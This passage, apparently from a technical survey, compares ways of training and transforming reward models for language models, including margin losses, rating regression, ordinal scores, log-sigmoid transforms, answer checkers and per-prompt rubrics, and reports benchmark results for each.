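The scaled loss did best from both starting points. RewardBench only tests which response gets the higher reward, so these scores show that strength labels improve the ordering, but not whether they improve the gaps. When the same researchers built the three losses into DPO, the resulting language models got effectively identical scores (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9) on Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

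Their data cleaning also removed some of the information about near-equal responses. They dropped the 22% of pairs for which the averaged preference rounded to zero, and another 10% on which people disagreed widely. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed all slight preferences from a later dataset in the same series. Such filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a reward model trained only on clear preferences has little chance to learn which responses should get similar rewards.

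### A margin from the model's own predictions

Collecting strength labels is expensive where quality is subjective, as when a chatbot plays a fictional character. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use a margin that needs no extra labels. Their reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next word, and the "act-adaptive margin" is

M = log probability of the preferred response − log probability of the rejected one.

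The loss is −log sigmoid(gap − M), where the gap is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's. The margin M is large when the network assigns a much higher probability to the preferred response, so the gap must be larger too. M is negative when the rejected response is more probable, and a smaller gap is then enough. A small additional term trains the network to keep producing good text, because the margin is much less useful if that ability declines.

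ChARM matched human judgments about 13 percentage points more often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Part of the gain came from a procedure that adds automatically labelled data. Without that procedure, ChARM improved on the ordinary model by 12.1 points in judging whether a reply fits the character's background and by 11.3 points in judging how engaging the reply is. These gains are large, but the baseline was weak, since the ordinary model matched human judgments only 55% to 57% of the time and guessing would match them 50% of the time.

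With exact fitting and unbounded rewards, the gaps would differ between pairs by the differences in M. I doubt those are the right differences, because a response can be improbable just because it is long or unusual. Fang and colleagues' formula, as written, adds up log probabilities over the whole response, so a long preferred reply paired with a short rejected one would tend to get a negative margin even if everyone strongly preferred the long reply.

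### Rating each response

Training on ratings instead of rankings avoids reward collapse. If people score each response and the reward model learns to predict the scores by minimising the squared difference, a perfect fit reproduces the scores. Three right answers rated 4 and five wrong ones rated 0 get rewards of 4 and 0, and four good stories rated 3 all get 3. The loss also rises if the gap between two rewards becomes wider than the gap between their scores, which no loss on a single ranking can ensure.

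People use rating scales differently, which is why developers turned to rankings in the first place. Ratings are also coarse. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated the helpfulness of both responses in each pair and also compared them. The difference in ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90), but people consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

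This is why Wang, Bukharin and colleagues combined the two. They first trained a model on ratings alone, and it scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Training it further on preferences with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7. Extrapolating the change in its weights beyond the end of the second stage raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the benchmark in October 2024.

The second stage can undo what the first one fixed. In the free-parameter model, a gap that starts at the value implied by the ratings grows with further training like any other gap, so its starting value matters less with every step. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, but after the second stage and the extrapolation, the final model's rewards on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. The researchers therefore recommend the rating model for filtering data by an absolute threshold and the combined model for reinforcement learning. The rating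 model may be worth reconsidering for reinforcement learning that depends on the size of the gaps.

### Scores with a meaning

An ordinal reward model predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores instead of predicting a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the digits 1 to 9 as scores, and each digit's probability is the one the language model assigns to it as the next word. Training on a pair maximises the probability that a score drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. The reward is the average score, weighted by probability.

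The method's gradient moves the preferred response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, so training on pairs alone still pushes gaps to be wide. This push weakens as the two responses' likely scores stop overlapping. The model fits a pair perfectly if it is certain that the scores are 6 and 5, or that they are 9 and 1, so a perfect fit doesn't determine the gap. With nine ranked responses, however, the only perfect fit is 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1, for every prompt.

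The paper's second method, region flooding tuning, gives the scores a meaning by adding a label to each response: good (7–9), normal (4–6) or bad (1–3). If two responses are both good, training counts only scores from 7 to 9, so a perfect fit separates them by at most 2. Unlike a margin, this sets an upper limit on the gap. For pairs with different labels, the method slightly widens the permitted combinations of scores so that training still pushes the two apart.

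The 32-billion-parameter version without quality labels averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best earlier model in the comparison and 7.4 above the weakest. In the more informative comparison, where only the loss differed, the ordinal loss beat Bradley–Terry by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

Quality labels improved the meaning of the scores more than their accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model's average slipped to 73.9, which the researchers attribute to errors in the labels, most of which came from AI. But its average calibration error, the gap between its confidence about quality levels and how often it was right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. On 200 responses experts had picked as clearly good or clearly bad, the model trained with labels scored the good ones closer to 7–9 and the bad ones closer to 1–3. When people labelled 31,000 role-playing examples by hand, accuracy rose by about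 one to two points on average.

### Transforming the rewards after training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change its output. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward r with

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. They derive this from a goal: the trained language model should write the responses the starting model would have written, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's starting probability by the probability that it is good. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty multiplies by exp(reward/β), so with β = 1 the reward should be the log of the probability that the response is good. If "good" means better than the reference, the Bradley–Terry model gives that probability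 as sigmoid(r − r_ref).

The transformation leaves large differences between rewards below the reference and shrinks differences between those above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, training on the raw rewards multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10. Training on the transformed rewards raises that ratio by only 1%, which is more sensible if both responses are already excellent.

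In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed rewards produced more helpful and more harmless answers than raw rewards at every distance from the starting model. The trained model also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, two habits that reward models overrate. For harmlessness, the reference reward was the reward of a refusal; for helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses. Subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made the results worse, so both parts of the formula were necessary.

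The method addresses overoptimisation and can't reverse reward collapse, because an increasing transformation gives equal inputs equal outputs. If the responses to a story prompt and a factual question both have rewards of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, they have the same 85th percentile, so subtracting it and applying the same curve gives both prompts the same four new values. The new spacing may suit one of the prompts better, but it is still the same for both.

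The exception is a reference that brings in information from outside the reward model. A developer who knows that only the top two answers to the factual question are right could use the second as the reference for that question. After the collapsed rewards are multiplied by 4 to put them on the Bradley–Terry scale, this reference shrinks the gap between the two right answers from 1.2 to 0.43, but the gap between the second and third answers only from 1.6 to 1.09.

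### Checkers for closed-ended prompts

Many developers now avoid rankings for questions with a definite answer. A program compares the final answer with a stored one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For the eight answers about New Zealand's capital, the program returns three 1s and five 0s, whereas a reward model trained with U(z) = z would give four of each. These developers use reward models only for open-ended prompts, where no program can judge the answer.

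This division of labour is a stronger form of prompt-dependent reward, and Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on sets of 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat. They also varied the grader, which was either a checker or a reward model that never saw the right answers. In the table, MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers a model's answers on open-ended requests.

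| Training prompts | Grader | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
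| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker, reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

On mathematics prompts, the choice of grader made little difference to mathematical ability, since a one-point gap on 500 problems is within sampling error. If the reward model had been bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, training on its scores should have helped much less than training on a checker. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode some information about correctness. They didn't measure its reward gaps, though, so the result shows only that any flaws in those gaps did little harm here.

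The last two rows compare one grader for everything with a separate grader for each kind of prompt. Separate graders raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5, and made no real difference on Arena-Hard. This only weakly supports the idea that closed-ended prompts need their own kind of reward. Checkers did have a consistent advantage of a few points on code, which none of these runs targeted.

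Mixing graders also raises a scaling problem that is easy to miss with a single reward model. A checker's scores run from 0 to 1, while a reward model's scores cover a much wider range, so the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20. The choice of divisor affects how strongly chat prompts influence training relative to math prompts, and it may account for some of the loss on AlpacaEval 2. Training in two stages avoids the problem because each stage uses only one grader. Training with the checker first and the reward model second produced scores of 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but it took twice as much training and scored only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

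### Writing the criteria for each prompt

Checkers can't grade a partly open-ended prompt, and a single label can't describe it. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) create separate grading instructions for each prompt before training begins. One language model writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, from the prompt alone. Another turns any explicit requirement, such as a word limit, into a small program.

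Each response then gets up to three scores between 0 and 1. A language model judges every criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the rubric score is the weighted average. The same model also gives an overall impression from 0 to 10, divided by 10. The third score is the share of programs that the response passes. The reward is

(rubric + programs + α × overall)/(2 + α),

or (rubric + α × overall)/(1 + α) if the prompt has no requirements that a program can check. The weight α was 1 for scoring benchmarks and fell over the course of reinforcement learning.

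A weighted rubric can handle the prompt that asks for New Zealand's capital and suggestions for a day there. Suppose the rubric gives a weight of 8 to naming Wellington and 1 each to two criteria about the suggestions. An answer that names Auckland scores at most 0.2, and one that names Wellington scores at least 0.8. The quality of the suggestions determines the remaining 0.2. The wide gap always falls between the right and wrong answers, whichever responses the language model writes.

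On RewardBench 2, a Qwen3.5 judge scored 80.0 using its overall impression alone and 85.1 using the combined reward. Its score in the "Ties" category, the part of the benchmark most sensitive to reward gaps, rose from 88.6 to 97.3. The rubric mattered most. When an open-weight model wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-5, the Ties score fell to 93.9 for the combined reward, and from 91.8 to 80.9 for rubrics alone.

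The combined reward also worked well for training language models. Weng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with their reward and with an ordinary reward model from the Skywork series. On a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 69.2 with the combined reward and 56.1 with the ordinary one, which was slightly below its score before training. On a writing test, the scores were nearly equal (59.3 and 58.7), so the advantage came mostly from requirements that the prompt states outright. Weng and colleagues also chose not to divide rewards by each group's standard deviation. Leaving out this step preserves the size of the gaps.

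These gaps may still be wrong, because they depend on weights that a language model chose, and nobody compared those weights with how much people care about each criterion. But the method doesn't fit a ranking, so it doesn't have to put the best of four similar stories at the top of the scale and the worst at the bottom.

### Requirements and behaviour under exact fitting

The table assumes that each pair or response has one label and that the network can fit every label. For methods that don't train a network on such labels, the last column describes the rewards they give directly.

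| Method | Information it needs | Do gaps still differ between prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive preference scaling | Comparisons only | No, one utility function applies to every pair |
| Margin and scaled losses | Strength of each preference | Partly, but not for single pairs with limited rewards |
| Act-adaptive margin | Comparisons and the model's own predictions | Partly, and the differences follow how likely the text is |
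| Rating regression | A rating for each response | Yes, gaps match the ratings |
| Ratings, then preferences | Ratings and strength of each preference | Partly, and the ratings' influence fades in the second stage |
| Ordinal scores alone | Comparisons only | Not reliably: free for pairs, identical for rankings of nine |
| Ordinal scores with quality labels | A good, normal or bad label for each response | Yes, within the range each label allows |
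| Log-sigmoid transformation | A reference response for each prompt | No, unless the reference adds outside information |
| Automatic checker | A stored answer or a test | Yes, for right and wrong answers |
| Prompt-level specification | A written rubric and a judge model | Yes, gaps follow the rubric and the judge |
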